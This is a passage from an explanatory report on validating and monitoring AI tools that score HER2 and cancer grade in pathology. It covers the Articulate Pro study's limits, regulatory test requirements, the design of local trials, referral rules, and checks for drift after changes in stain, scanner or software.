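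The diagnosis or grade group changed in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%) after review, in which colleagues settled the larger disagreements. Local boards judged that five of these changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected treatment. For example, one man newly diagnosed with low-grade cancer began regular monitoring.

No expert panel set a reference diagnosis, so the study doesn't establish that the 21 changes were correct. The tool also wasn't the only influence. More than a third of the cases went to a second pathologist, who knew the first one's opinion, and a second opinion can change a report without AI.

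The study also doesn't show whether AI reduced variation between clinicians. Testing this would require several pathologists to grade the same new cases independently, with and without the tool. The overall mix of grades didn't change significantly at any hospital, but two pathologists can produce the same mix while disagreeing about many individual patients.

The evidence on workload is better. Pathologists ordered special stains for significantly fewer cases at all three hospitals. Reports were ready about 30 hours sooner at one hospital, with no significant change at the other two. The study compared earlier and later periods rather than randomised groups, so other changes may have contributed. The tool's maker helped design the study and write the paper, but did not help analyse the data.

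Articulate Pro didn't measure deaths, relapses or other patient outcomes, so it can't show whether a change of grade that leads to different treatment helps or harms the patient.

### What regulators require

The US label requires an FDA-authorised test to select patients with HER2-low or HER2-ultralow breast cancer. The EMA's label requires a CE-marked test, meaning one whose maker declares that it meets EU rules, or another validated test if no CE-marked test is available. When the FDA extended the drug's approval to early-stage disease, it also approved two tests to identify HER2-positive patients, an antibody stain and a gene probe.

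A drug can be approved for a use that has no authorised test. The FDA label also covers other solid tumours that score 3+, but notes that no authorised test for them is currently available.

These rules specify the score and the kind of test, but not how the developer of an AI scoring tool should establish the right score, for instance how many pathologists must read each slide. *HER2-Low Breast Cancer* reports that several such tools already have a CE mark, including Visiopharm HER2-CONNECT, Paige HER2Complete and Ventana uPath HER2.

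The most direct official guidance on reference standards is the set of Good Machine Learning Practice principles that the FDA published with the British and Canadian regulators in 2021. It says that developers should use the best available methods to build a reference dataset and should understand its limitations. This is broad enough to allow either a single pathologist or a panel of six. Friends of Cancer Research still lists the choice of reference standards for HER2 tools as an open question. A hospital therefore can't assume that two authorised tools will give the same scores.

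### Before a hospital starts using a tool

A local trial should begin with cases that two pathologists have read independently, without seeing the tool's scores. The hospital then runs the tool on the same slides and converts every score, from the pathologists and the tool, into the treatment that score would allow for the patient. If the tool's scores and the pathologists' scores lead to different treatments much more often than the two pathologists' scores do, the tool isn't ready for use at that hospital.

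The trial needs enough cases to find uncommon errors. If the tool and a pathologist would treat 10 of 200 patients differently, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. If they never differ in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Consecutive cases give a fair estimate of the rate in the clinic, and a separate group of borderline cases shows how often treatment would differ near the thresholds.

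Hospitals that exchange patients or pool data should also score a shared set of slides, which can reveal how much their readings differ. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted HER2 interpretation for breast cancers in a multi-laboratory study*, 35 laboratories read 53 breast cancer samples by eye and all agreed on only 14, of which 13 scored 0 and one scored 3+. Sending out digital images tests only the scoring, while sending out unstained tissue also tests each laboratory's stain and scanner.

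Hospitals can use the shared slides to check whether one tool scores consistently higher than another, as in the Digital PATH pair. They can then agree on cut-offs, provided they test the cut-offs on different slides before using them.

The hospital should also set referral rules before it uses the tool on its first patient. A second pathologist could read every case in which the tool gives no answer, the tool's score and the first pathologist's would lead to different treatments, or the result is close to a threshold that applies to that patient. For at least a random sample of cases, the first pathologist should record her score before she sees the tool's, so the hospital can count how often a wrong score from the tool leads her to change a correct one.

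Articulate Pro's third hospital gave up the phase with separate readings after 11 cases because entering data and settling disagreements took too long. Checking a random sample of one case in ten may be more realistic than checking every case for a few weeks and then stopping.

### After a change in guideline, stain or software

A tool that passed its trial can become unreliable when something around it changes. Each kind of change calls for a different check.

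| Change | Possible effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New scoring guideline | A 0 no longer means the same thing | Pathologists rescore the reference slides under the new rules |
| New antibody or staining machine | Faint staining becomes darker or paler | Stain fresh sections of the reference tissue |
| New scanner | Colour and sharpness change | Rescan the same glass slides |
| Software update | The tool gives the same image a different score | Rerun the stored images |
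| New mix of patients | More cases fall near a threshold | Repeat the double reading on recent cases |

Hospitals also need a way to notice unannounced changes, and the simplest is to track how often the tool gives each score. If it normally gives 15% of patients a score of 0 and scores 100 patients a month, the monthly figure will usually vary by chance between about 8% and 22%. If it reaches 30% one month, the hospital has good reason to look for a fault in the stain or a change in referrals.

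Each hospital's figures have to be compared with its own baseline. Before Articulate Pro began, the share of biopsies with cancer ranged from 55% to 76% across its three hospitals, so a share that was normal at one could have indicated a problem at another.

Monthly counts of each score can miss errors that cancel out. If the tool wrongly raises ten patients from 0 to 1+ and wrongly lowers ten others from 1+ to 0, the totals stay the same but 20 patients have the wrong score. Only a regular sample of independent double readings, by pathologists who have not seen the tool's scores, is likely to reveal such errors.
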